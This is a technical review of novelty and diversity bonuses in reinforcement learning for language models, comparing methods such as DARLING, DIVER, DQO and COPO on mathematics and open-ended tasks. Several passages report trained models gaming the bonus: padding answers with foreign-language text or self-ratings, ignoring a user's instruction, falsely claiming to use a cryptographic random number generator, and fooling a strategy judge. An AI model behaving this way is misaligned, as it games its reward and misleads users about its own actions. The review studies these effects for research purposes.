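Dai and colleagues connect their critic to the same formula. They prove that, under linear assumptions, the disagreement between heads approaches a multiple of √b(h) as data accumulates. The multiple is proportional to √((1 − ζ)/ζ), where ζ is the share of the data that each head trains on. It is zero when every head trains on all the data, but their four-head critic was trained that way and did about as well as 16 heads that each trained on half. The four heads' disagreement must have come from something else, such as different starting weights, so the theorem can't explain that critic's gain.

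#### Choosing among finished responses

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without training anything. For most tasks they generated 6,400 responses per question, then picked responses one at a time, always taking the one with the largest bonus given those already picked. They measured how many picks it took to reach a correct answer and compared this with picking at random.

The bonus improved this measure by more than 50% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on two mathematics benchmarks, a programming benchmark and a number puzzle. The largest gains came on hard questions. Weaker models, including a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their internal vectors separate good ideas less well.

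These results show that the vectors contain useful information about which answers differ, but not that the method saves computation, since the model still has to generate the whole pool. The method is most useful when checking an answer takes a lot of time or money. In a small test with generated protein sequences, the average number of picks before a plausible one fell from 240.3 to 6.7, although the test used predicted structure scores instead of laboratory tests.

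#### Using the bonus in training

In training, Tuyls and colleagues add the bonus to the reward with a weight of 0.01. They compute Σ only from the current group, after subtracting the group's average vector, so nothing carries over from earlier steps. The method rewards differences within a group, measured with the model's own vectors.

The bonus's small weight makes its effect almost negligible in groups with both right and wrong answers. With half the responses correct, the bonus can change the difference between two advantages by only about 0.02. But when every response in a group is correct, the bonus alone determines the update. For example, if three of four correct responses have the vector (1, 0) and the fourth has (0, 1), the bonuses after subtracting the average are 0.05 for each of the three and 0.45 for the fourth. The total rewards are then 1.0005 for each of the three and 1.0045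 for the fourth. The standard GRPO formula divides by their tiny standard deviation, which gives advantages of −0.58 for each of the three and +1.73 for the fourth.

Unlike Song and colleagues, Tuyls and colleagues keep the bonus in groups where every response is correct. They instead remove it from groups where every response is wrong, because they found it hurt performance there.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained three times with each method. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems with 80 samples as the GRPO model did with 256. On all three mathematics benchmarks, the bonus preserved or improved the base model's pass@k at large k, while GRPO fell below the base model. The bonus reduced accuracy somewhat at small k and made each training step take 1.37 times as long. The AIME comparison uses 30 problems, which were also used to choose the checkpoints.

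The model trained with the bonus also gave responses to MATH problems that were less probable under the base model than the base model's own responses, whereas training with GRPO made responses more probable. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign that the bonus leads to new behavior. Nonsense would also be improbable under the base model, so this evidence is convincing only alongside the pass@k results.

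### Fixed references and memories

What is unfamiliar to a model changes as it trains. If training raises a rare solution's probability from 2% to 60%, a bonus based on the current policy stops favoring that solution and starts favoring whatever has become rare. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) argue in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* that this drift weakens the signal. They measure surprise under a frozen copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, so the same text gets the same score throughout training.

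Their responses run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable. The novelty score s is therefore the average surprise of only the 100 most surprising tokens in a response. For each question, they compare the scores of the correct responses:

$$z = \text{clip}\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},\,-2,\,2\right), \qquad R = r + 0.1\,z$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s among the correct responses. A correct response one standard deviation above the mean gains 0.1, and one a standard deviation below loses 0.1. Wrong responses get no bonus.

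Maniparambil and colleagues use only the 100 most surprising tokens partly because their average varied more between responses to one puzzle, by 0.276 compared with 0.024 for the average over all tokens. But dividing by σ removes any difference in scale, so a small spread would not by itself shrink the bonus. The stronger reason is that an average over 25,000 tokens mostly reflects formatting and connecting words, while the most surprising tokens are more likely to mark a choice of approach.

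The experiment tested whether training on logic puzzles alone could improve a model's mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model first learned from worked puzzle solutions, then from reinforcement learning with an algorithm related to GRPO. On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, pass@32 was 23% before reinforcement learning, 29% after reinforcement learning without the bonus, and 36% with it. Pass@1 barely changed, from 2.8% to 3.2%.

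The bonus run solved 16 problems that the plain run missed, but missed 9 that the plain run solved. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so the seven-point gain could be luck. Among the training puzzles, accuracy on Bridges, which involves connecting islands, was much lower with the bonus (46.0%) than with plain training (79.5%), although accuracy on Pattern was higher (66.7%, up from 53.5%).

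Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gain to recovery from dead ends. They trained a classifier to label short passages of reasoning and found that plain reinforcement learning cut tentative hypotheses from 2.0 to 0.6 per response and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. The bonus brought these back to 1.2 and 0.41. But on the 16 problems that only the bonus run solved, just 3 of its 24 successful responses combined tentative hypotheses and backtracking in the pattern they were looking for, so recovery may have helped with some of these problems but was absent from most of the successes.

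They also did not test the frozen reference against the current policy at full scale, so the case for it rests mainly on the argument about drift. But a frozen reference keeps rewarding a once-rare solution even after it has become the model's usual one, so the score does not discourage a new collapse onto that solution.

A memory that grows during training deals with this by making repeated ideas familiar. In Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, a small separate model turns each response into a vector, and the method stores the vectors of earlier responses to the same question. A new correct response earns

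$$b = 1 - \max_{z'\in\Phi}\cos(z,z')$$

where z is its vector and Φ contains the stored vectors and those of the other responses in its group. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the most similar response has a cosine of 0.95, the bonus is 0.05, and if it has a cosine of 0.6, the bonus is 0.4. One close match is enough to remove nearly all of the bonus, however different the other responses are.

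Hu and colleagues add the bonus after GRPO has standardized the rewards, so it can still favor a new solution when every response is correct. On six mathematics benchmarks, the bonus alone raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average pass@1 from 47.1% to 51.1% and its pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. Gains of similar size on both measures are unusual among these methods. These results suggest that variety among correct answers doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least in a model this small.

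### When unfamiliar text is only noise

The main objection to all these bonuses is that something can be unfamiliar without being worth exploring. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, from October 2026, describes a case where a count bonus favors watching a random display over making a useful inspection. This can happen with a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times an outcome has been seen. Suppose the display shows a new random pattern each time, while the inspection has only two possible results. Every pattern has a count of 1, so the agent gets the full bonus however long it watches. After 100 inspections, each result has come up about 50 times, and the bonus for seeing it again is about 0.14. The bonus therefore keeps favoring the display, even though the agent learns nothing useful from it.

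A language model can earn a novelty bonus by writing random text. A string of arbitrary digits has low probability under a frozen reference model, and a new string will not match anything in a memory of earlier outputs. Random network distillation helps when the noise repeats, because the predictor eventually learns the target network's fixed output for it, but fresh noise can stay unfamiliar indefinitely.

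Tuyls and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their selection experiments. Their bonus beat random selection for four of the five ways they generated the pool of responses, but not when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes improbable tokens much more common. They suspect that the incoherent responses looked novel but were no more likely to be correct. MERCI needs a filter against irrelevant material, which suggests a similar weakness in training.

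Sensible text can also contain noise. Suppose a proof could call a variable x, n or k with equal probability. Whichever letter the model picks adds about 1.1 nats to the total surprise of the response, although the choice doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. Perplexity doesn't separate this kind of uncertainty from real doubt about how to solve the problem. Disagreement between critic heads separates them better, since heads trained on enough data should all learn that the letter has no effect on the reward. In theory, that makes it the signal best protected against noise, but Dai and colleagues did not test it against deliberate noise.

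Some evidence even suggests that uncertainty is a bad sign on hard problems. Hu and colleagues examined 600 partial solutions and found that those with lower average token entropy were more likely to lead to a correct answer. The correlation was modest (−0.23) but stronger than for any of the 20 other measures they tried. When a model is failing, their full method therefore has it continue from the partial solution with the lowest entropy, after averaging over similar ones, which is the opposite of what a curiosity bonus would encourage.

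On its own, this lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points compared with GRPO. Combined with the novelty bonus, it raised pass@16 to 73.2%, compared with 70.6% for the bonus alone. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the bonus keeping several approaches available and the entropy measure then selecting a promising one to continue. This would mean that unfamiliarity is useful among correct answers, while confidence is the better guide among incorrect ones.

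IMAGINE's results seem to contradict this, since it rewards only unfamiliar wrong answers and gained most on its hardest puzzle. The tasks may explain the difference. A wrong attempt at Countdown is often still a sensible combination of a few numbers, and a person would solve the puzzle by trying different combinations. A long mathematics problem allows far more answers that are both wrong and unusual. None of these studies compared the two approaches on the same task.

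The random display is also an imperfect model of mathematics training, because the checker's verdicts don't vary and the only noise comes from what the model writes. Giving the bonus only to correct responses, as Maniparambil and Hu and their colleagues do, excludes most gibberish, though it may still reward odd padding around a correct answer. The useful inspection has no close counterpart either, because a model answering in one go gets no new outside information until it has finished.

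Both parts of the example also apply to models that use tools. Running a test on code is an inspection with few possible results, while a search engine can keep supplying unseen pages. The search bonus that Zhai and colleagues tried rewards new documents whether or not they help answer the question.

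## The case for rewarding differences among responses to the same prompt

Someone who asks for ten story ideas usually wants ten different ideas, not ten versions of the best one. Group diversity bonuses reward this variety during training. Researchers who favor them see a varied set of good answers as a goal in its own right, useful for brainstorming, writing fiction and generating scientific hypotheses. They also expect single answers to improve, because a group of responses with several different ideas is more likely to include one that works, which training can then reinforce.

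Song and colleagues' Batch penalty compares only final answers, so it ignores differences in method. Comparing whole responses avoids this but requires a definition of what counts as different. The simplest measures compare wording, and more elaborate ones are designed to disregard it.

### Shared words and shared formulas

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, start with word overlap. Their method, DIVER, uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The textual diversity of response i in a group of K is

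$$TD_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(1-\text{BLEU}(o_i,o_j)\big)$$

If a response has BLEU scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 against three others, its textual diversity is 0.4.

Two students can write the same proof in different words, so DIVER has a second measure based on formulas. Equational diversity is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response in the group:

$$ED_i = \frac{\lvert F_i \setminus F_{-i}\rvert}{\lvert F_i\rvert}$$

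where F_i is the set of formulas in response i and F_{−i} the set of formulas in all the others. A response with ten formulas, three of them unique to it, scores 0.3. DIVER adds the bonus to the reward of correct responses only, up to a cap, with a weight that falls during training.

Before testing the bonus, Hu, Zhang and colleagues checked whether variety in the training samples matters. They trained one model on the more diverse responses that GRPO had sampled and another on the less diverse ones. The first model scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics tests and 2.6 points higher on tests from other fields. During training, the share of problems on which all its attempts failed was also 3.1 points lower, which fits the argument that varied groups find more solutions.

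When DIVER's bonus combined the formula and wording measures, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks. The best rival exploration method, which tries to keep token entropy from collapsing, averaged 41.8. The formula measure alone gave 43.0 and the wording measure alone 42.3, so the formula measure seems to account for most of the gain. On three tests of science and general knowledge, the combined version averaged 58.8 and the same rival 56.0.

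The largest gain in pass@32 was on AIME 2025, from 43.3% to 50.0%, or two more problems out of 30. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also sampled up to 1,024 responses per problem on three competition benchmarks. They report that all the trained models still beat the base model, unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments, and that DIVER generally did best.

### A classifier for meaning

A model can reduce the word overlap between its responses just by rephrasing the same answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, therefore trained a classifier to judge whether two responses mean the same thing. For open-ended prompts, they trained it on human judgments of 1,000 pairs of responses. It agreed with people on 78% of 100 new pairs, more than GPT-4o did.

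Their method, DARLING, multiplies the quality of a response by the share of the other responses that differ from it:

$$R_i = r_i \times \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(y_i,y_j)$$

where d is 1 if the classifier judges two responses different and 0 if it judges them equivalent.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with four jokes about programming. Two rely on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two each use a different idea. A bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while each of the non-bug jokes has a diversity of 1. Suppose a reward model gives all four a quality of 0.9. Multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 0.6 for each bug joke and 0.9 for each of the others. DARLING subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.15 for the bug jokes and +0.15 for the others. Training therefore makes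 the bug jokes less likely even though they are as good as the others. A bug joke would need 1.5 times the quality to earn the same reward.

#### Results on open-ended prompts

Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users, then counted distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that have many reasonable answers. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 5.28 distinct answers per prompt before training, 2.08 after GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. DARLING also scored higher than GRPO on quality in AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, was 55.2%, compared with 48.7% for GRPO.

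More than half of that quality gain comes from a change unrelated to diversity. DARLING drops the GRPO baseline's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies noise when a reward model gives several responses nearly the same score. Removing the division from GRPO raises its win rate to 52.6% but its distinct answers only to 2.28, so the bonus does explain the recovered variety. The two changes work best together, since DARLING produces just 3.35 distinct answers when the division is restored.

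The count of distinct answers also comes from a classifier trained on the same human judgments as DARLING's reward classifier, so the test measures something very close to what the training rewarded.

Multiplying quality by diversity avoids having to tune a weight λ, but otherwise the choice between multiplying and adding seems to matter little. When Li and colleagues standardized the two scores and added them instead, the model gave 5.23 distinct answers and won 53.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. On creative writing prompts from another benchmark, adding did slightly better than multiplying, at 69.2% compared with 68.8%.

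Replacing the classifier with a measure of word overlap made a bigger difference. Li and colleagues tried a version that rewards four-word sequences found in no other response. Its win rates were similar to DARLING's, but it produced only 3.59 distinct answers, which means that much of the new wording repeated the same ideas.

#### Results on mathematics

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on labels from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and it matched those labels 89% of the time. They trained two Qwen base models and tested them on four sets of competition problems. With the 4-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 was 23.4% after GRPO and 26.9% after DARLING, while average pass@128 was 53.4% after GRPO and 61.0% after DARLING. With the 14-billion-parameter model, average pass@128 was 60.0% after GRPO and 70.2% after DARLING.

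These results are better evidence that variety can improve single answers. Dividing by the standard deviation barely changed GRPO's scores here, because a checker's rewards have no noise to magnify. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but the gains also appear on OlympiadBench, which has 675. The smaller model's pass@1 on that benchmark rose from 42.3% to 45.5%, and its pass@128 rose from 70.4% to 74.4%.

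When the bonus instead rewarded unusual four-word sequences, average pass@1 fell to 22.5%, lower than with plain GRPO. The model had learned to increase its reward by adding text in other languages or remarks about how hard the problem was. In one case, it solved a geometry problem and then discussed which parts had felt fuzzy and how it would rate itself.

#### When a reason counts as a new answer

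A meaning classifier doesn't fully prevent padding either. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user shopping for a leather wallet asks for a single store to try first and says the model doesn't need to give its whole thought process. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it suggests Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with a long list of reasons.

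Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy responses meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. But the user had asked for no reasoning, so some of this variety comes from not following the instruction. The same thing happens when the model has to pick a number from 1 to 100. It chooses 53 in two of four attempts, and in three of the four it claims to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a model answering in text alone doesn't have.

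The classifier probably encourages this because it compares entire responses. A repeated answer can look new if the explanation around it changes. A one-word answer has no explanation to vary, so the reward favors making short answers longer.

### Volume instead of average distance

DARLING's classifier gives only a yes or no for each pair of responses. Embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, can also indicate how different two responses are. If the bonus is a response's average distance from the rest of its group, which is the obvious choice, a model can maximize it with very few ideas, as Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*.

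Suppose four responses are represented by vectors, and the distance between two vectors is one minus their cosine similarity. If two vectors point one way and the other two point the opposite way, four of the six pairs have a distance of 2 and two have a distance of 0, so the average is 1.33. If all four vectors are at right angles to one another, every pair has a distance of 1, so the average is lower even though the group has four ideas instead of two.

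Chen and colleagues' method, DQO, uses volume instead. It puts the dot products of the vectors in a matrix L, whose determinant equals the squared volume of the shape the vectors span. For two responses with cosine c,

$$\det L = \begin{vmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{vmatrix} = 1 - c^2$$

This is 1 when the vectors are at right angles, 0.19 when c is 0.9, and 0 when they coincide. In the example with four responses, the group with two ideas has a volume of 0, because its vectors all lie along one line, and the group with four ideas has a volume of 1.

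The method rewards the logarithm of the determinant, which falls toward minus infinity as two responses become identical. To keep training stable, Chen and colleagues add the identity matrix I before taking the determinant. The group with two ideas then scores log 5, or 1.61, and the group with four scores log 16, or 2.77. Each response earns the amount by which it raises the score of the rest:

$$b_i = \log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

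where L_{−i} leaves out response i. In a group of two, each response earns 0.69 if the vectors are at right angles and 0.41 if they coincide.

This is closely related to the elliptical bonus that Tuyls and colleagues use. By a standard identity for determinants, b_i equals log(1 + b), where b is the elliptical bonus of response i computed from the other responses in the group with λ = 1. Both methods therefore reward a response when its vector points in a direction that the others' vectors don't cover. DQO differs mainly in taking its vectors from a separate embedding model and giving the bonus much more weight.

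#### The city test

Chen and colleagues compared the two measures by training models to recommend a city to visit, with a short reason, and then sampling each model 100 times. After GRPO, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. With average distance as the bonus, it recommended New Orleans 48 times, Asheville 37 times, Budapest 8 times and Barcelona 7 times. With the determinant as the bonus, it recommended 11 cities: Budapest 45 times, Chiang Mai 22 times, New Orleans 19 times, Hanoi 7 times and seven others once each.

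The model recommended mostly two cities when trained with average distance, which is consistent with the argument. The determinant improved on this by less than the count of 11 suggests, since three cities still make up 86% of the recommendations. The chance that two random recommendations match is 94% after GRPO, 38% with average distance and 29% with the determinant, so most of the gain came from adding either diversity bonus.

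#### Results on other tasks

On GSM8K's school mathematics questions, DQO raised pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2% and left pass@1 about the same (76.3%, compared with 76.8% for GRPO). A token-entropy method scored slightly higher on both (92.6% and 77.0%). But on a general instruction-following dataset, it lowered the average reward-model score from 5.65 to 4.71, while DQO raised the score to 5.92. Chen and colleagues used a reward model even for mathematics because the language model padded its correct answers when trained with a simple answer checker.

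The bonus can also overwhelm quality if the identity matrix is scaled down too far. Multiplying the matrix by 0.1 restores much of the penalty for near-duplicates. In one comparison on the instruction-following dataset, this made responses far more varied but cut the average reward score from 6.56 to 3.44.

Chen and colleagues show that, in theory, the best policy for their objective picks whole sets of responses with probability proportional to the squared volume spanned by their vectors, with each vector lengthened according to the response's quality. A language model can't do this exactly because it samples each response independently. It can only spread its probability over several answers, and some will repeat by chance. If four answers are equally likely, four independent samples contain about 2.7 distinct answers on average.

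### Grouping responses by strategy

Embeddings are still sensitive to how a solution is presented. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, give the example of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two students might both use the quadratic formula, with one writing out every step and the other simplifying at once. Their solutions can have different embeddings even though the strategy is the same. A real change of strategy would be to factor the expression into (x − 2)(x − 3).

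Their method, Uniqueness-Aware RL, has a larger language model read all eight responses to a problem and group them by overall strategy. The judge's instructions are to ignore differences in substeps and details. The method then divides each GRPO advantage by a power of the size of its group of similar responses:

$$A_i' = \frac{A_i}{f_i^{\alpha}}$$

where f_i is the number of responses that use the same strategy as response i, including itself, and α is between 0 and 1.

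Suppose four of eight responses are correct, three by the quadratic formula and one by factoring, and no wrong response uses either strategy. Each correct response starts with an advantage of +1. With α = 1, the three that use the formula get +0.33 each and the one that factors keeps +1, so each strategy gets the same total weight, however many responses use it. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) similarly lowers the reward for responses that resemble others in the group, and interprets this as a correction for how often the model samples each kind of answer.

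As a side effect, the division makes training push hardest against unusual wrong responses, which is the opposite of what IMAGINE does. If three of the four wrong responses use the same strategy, each gets −0.33, while the fourth, which uses a different one, gets the full −1.

Dividing the advantage also has no effect when all eight responses are correct, because every advantage is already zero. DARLING changes the rewards before computing advantages, so it can still favor an unusual solution in such a group.

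Hu, Wang and colleagues summarize results by the area under the pass@k curve, scaled from 0 to 1. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems, with k up to 64, the area was 0.131 before training, 0.116 after GRPO and 0.160 with their method. On the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.217 with their method, against 0.205 for the best rival. The gains in medicine were tiny (0.564, against 0.560 for GRPO). The method consistently ranks ahead of its rivals, but the area can also grow because a model solves problems more often, not only because it uses more strategies.

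### Whether the scores track ways of reasoning

Hu, Zhang and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model to rank solutions from several methods, and it put DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases. They take this as a sign that their measures capture more than surface variation. However, the model ranked the solutions on completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency, so the result is weak evidence of whether they differ from one another.

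*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines two solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or view it differently, such as with coordinates instead of classical geometry. Seventeen annotators with engineering backgrounds compared 80 pairs of correct solutions. Each pair received two labels, which agreed 80% of the time.

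Word overlap and embedding distance often didn't match the annotators' judgments. One reason is that correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as restated conditions and standard setup. By Lee and colleagues' measure, the typical overlap was 61%, which can hide a difference in approach. Conversely, after small rewordings such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, pairs with the same approach scored as further apart than unaltered pairs with different approaches. DIVER's equational measure can also count a rearranged formula as a new one.

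To test more solutions, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group them by approach. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs and disagreed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had been unanimous. Judged against these groups, the existing measures could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four.

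#### What happens after training

Lee and colleagues then retrained Qwen models with DIVER and DQO and measured the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem. The smaller model's figures after training are averages of three runs, with standard deviations.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.71 ± 0.09 | 1.76 |
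| DQO | 1.69 ± 0.14 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.61 ± 0.09 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, formulas | 1.75 ± 0.12 | 1.57 |

Every method reduced the number of approaches. None of the three bonuses clearly improved on GRPO, and all three did worse than it with the larger model. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, regrouped solutions from the smaller models and also found fewer approaches after every kind of training.

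DIVER made the text more varied. Between training steps 25 and 100, however, 80.6% of the increase in textual diversity came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach, as the model learned more ways to write up the methods it already favored.

The bonus may still have helped accuracy. On OlympiadBench, the smaller model's average pass@32 was 66.5% with DIVER's wording measure and 65.1% with GRPO, although the model used slightly fewer approaches with the bonus. Perhaps writing out the same approach differently gives the model another chance to avoid an algebra mistake. If so, a rise in pass@k is not good evidence that a model has learned more strategies.

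These findings come from problems that the smaller models solved in at least 16 of 64 attempts, so they may not hold for harder ones. They also don't test DARLING. Its mathematics classifier probably measured more than strategy, since the labeling instructions count two solutions as different if they share a general approach but differ in important intermediate steps.

#### Rewarding approaches directly

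Using different approaches to the same problem seems to help. Lee and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model written plans for solving each problem and compared sets of 16 solutions that followed either one plan or four. Using four plans instead of one raised pass@16 from 81.7% to 86.2% and majority-vote accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9%. GPT-5.2 wrote these plans. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, the gains were only about two points.

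Lee and colleagues tried rewarding the number of approaches directly. During training, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model grouped the correct responses by approach. In one version, each response earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n was the size of its group, and two other versions used similar amounts. The Qwen judge counted between 1.66 and 1.79 approaches per problem in the trained models' responses, about the same as the 1.70 it counted after GRPO. But GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, counted only 1.43 to 1.50, compared with 1.79 after GRPO. The models had apparently learned to produce differences that the Qwen judge counted as separate approaches and GPT-5.2 did not.

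This is a serious problem for Uniqueness-Aware RL, which also relies on one language model to identify strategies during training. It doesn't directly refute the method, because Lee and colleagues added a bonus to DIVER instead of dividing the advantages, and they tested only one small model.

Hu, Wang and colleagues have some human evidence for their method. They collected the known solution methods for 20 AIME problems and checked how many appeared among the correct answers in 32 samples. Their trained model covered more methods than the original model on 4 problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, the trained model found all five known methods, while the original found two.

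The two studies count different things. Lee and colleagues compare equal numbers of correct solutions, whereas a model in Hu, Wang and colleagues' test can cover more methods just by getting more of its 32 attempts right. Their test also does not count valid methods that are missing from the human solutions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts such methods separately when comparing models with a human reference set. Hu, Wang and colleagues compared their model only with the one they started from, so plain GRPO might have produced the same four improvements.

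## The case for bonuses when quality is judged by a reward model

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, where a short program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A request to summarize a post or suggest a cocktail has no answer key and many good answers, so training relies on a reward model instead. Developers usually fit this model under the Bradley-Terry assumption, which says that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

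$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where x is the prompt and r the reward. If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. If they differ by 1, the better one wins 73% of the time. The estimate of r comes from a limited set of comparisons, so it can be badly wrong about responses unlike any in that set.

A bonus can therefore serve two purposes. The first is to make the model try responses whose reward is uncertain, so that new comparisons improve the reward estimate. Variety is needed only to collect those comparisons, and the finished model may be as repetitive as before. The second is to keep the finished model's outputs varied, usually with a fixed reward model.

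### Collecting more informative comparisons

The methods for the first job build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. When training maximizes reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the optimal policy is the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Reading this backwards, the policy implies a reward for each response, up to a constant for each prompt:

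$$h(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict people's choices. In the online version, the model writes new responses, a person or another model compares them, and training continues with these comparisons added to the data.

Online DPO can still miss a better answer for a very long time. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a problem with only two possible responses. If the reference model almost never gives the better one, there is a fixed chance that every policy produced in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls well short of the best. That is about 260 rounds with β = 0.02 and about 134,000 with β = 0.01. A small β is supposed to let the model move far from its starting point, but it doesn't help if the model never produces the better response.

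The remedy is to be optimistic about responses that annotators haven't judged. Suppose annotators have compared response A with many others but have never seen response B. Rewards of 0 and 2 for B fit the data equally well, and an optimistic method assumes 2. The model then writes B more often, annotators judge it, and the estimated reward falls if they judge it to be bad.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, turn this into a term in the loss. When they fit the reward, they favor reward functions under which the best possible policy would score highly. Adding 100 to every reward for a prompt would achieve that without changing any preference, so they require the average reward to be zero on responses from a fixed "calibration" policy. The value of the best policy then works out as

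$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. This value is high when the policy gives the calibration responses less probability than the reference model does. Optimism therefore reduces to a simple addition to DPO, a penalty on the log-probability of familiar responses. Xie and colleagues arrive at nearly the same penalty, using responses from the initial model, and describe it as a one-line change to DPO. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) also adds an optimism term when fitting the reward.

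Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the bonus when nobody will collect further comparisons. An optimistic guess is useful only if someone later checks it, so with a fixed dataset their method keeps the model close to the calibration responses.

#### Adding visit counts

A penalty on familiar responses pushes the model away from what it used to say without indicating which alternatives remain untested. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, use counts to make that distinction. Their method, COPO, maximizes

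$$\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)} \log\sigma\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+c}}\right]$$

The first part is ordinary DPO, where y⁺ is the preferred response in each pair and y⁻ is the rejected one. In the second part, N(x, y) is how often response y has come up for prompt x, c is a small constant, and λ is the weight of the bonus.

With this objective, total regret over T rounds provably grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on average regret per round therefore falls to about a tenth. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features of the text, and that each round finds the best policy for an optimistic objective.

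That objective contains a more general uncertainty term. Replacing it with a count requires the further assumption that prompts and responses form a finite table in which each entry has its own feature. Even then, the two terms seem to agree only roughly. For example, if a model splits its probability evenly between two untried responses to a single prompt, with c = 1, the general term is 0.71 and the count bonus is 1. The theorem is better read as motivation for COPO than as a guarantee about it.

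Real responses almost never repeat, so Bai and colleagues estimate N with the same coin-flip technique as MERCI. Training has three iterations, each on a different part of a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs. For every prompt, the current model writes one new response. A small ranking model compares it with the two in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three become the new training pair.

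On AlpacaEval 2.0, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 33.2% of length-corrected comparisons after online DPO, 34.7% after Self-Exploring Language Models and 35.5% after COPO. The 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model won 22.2%, 24.3% and 26.9%, respectively. Without the length correction, the Llama model won less often after COPO (32.9%) than after Self-Exploring Language Models (34.8%).

The bonus may also have encouraged longer answers. Between the second and third iterations, the Zephyr model's answers grew by about 5% and its corrected win rate slipped from 27.2%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the counter scored longer text as more novel. But the final answers were only about 1% longer than online DPO's, so the effect was small.

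### Paying for surprising words

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, want the finished model to stay varied. Their bonus measures prediction error, like the one in IMAGINE, but for each token instead of each complete response. It works as follows:

1. The language model chooses a token. A frozen reference model supplies a vector for the text before that token and another for the text after it.
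2. A small network compresses both vectors. A second network sees the first compressed vector and the chosen token, and tries to predict the second compressed vector.
3. If the token was the model's most likely choice, the bonus is zero. Otherwise it is the size of the prediction error.
4. After rescaling, the method multiplies the bonus by a small weight, between 0.04 and 0.08, and adds it to the token's reward. The reward model's score arrives only at the end of the response.
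5. Training updates the policy with PPO and the small networks with the same text, so transitions that come up often gradually stop earning much.

The bonus is calculated without comparing responses. The argument is that if less common words keep earning some reward, the model will continue the same text in different ways.

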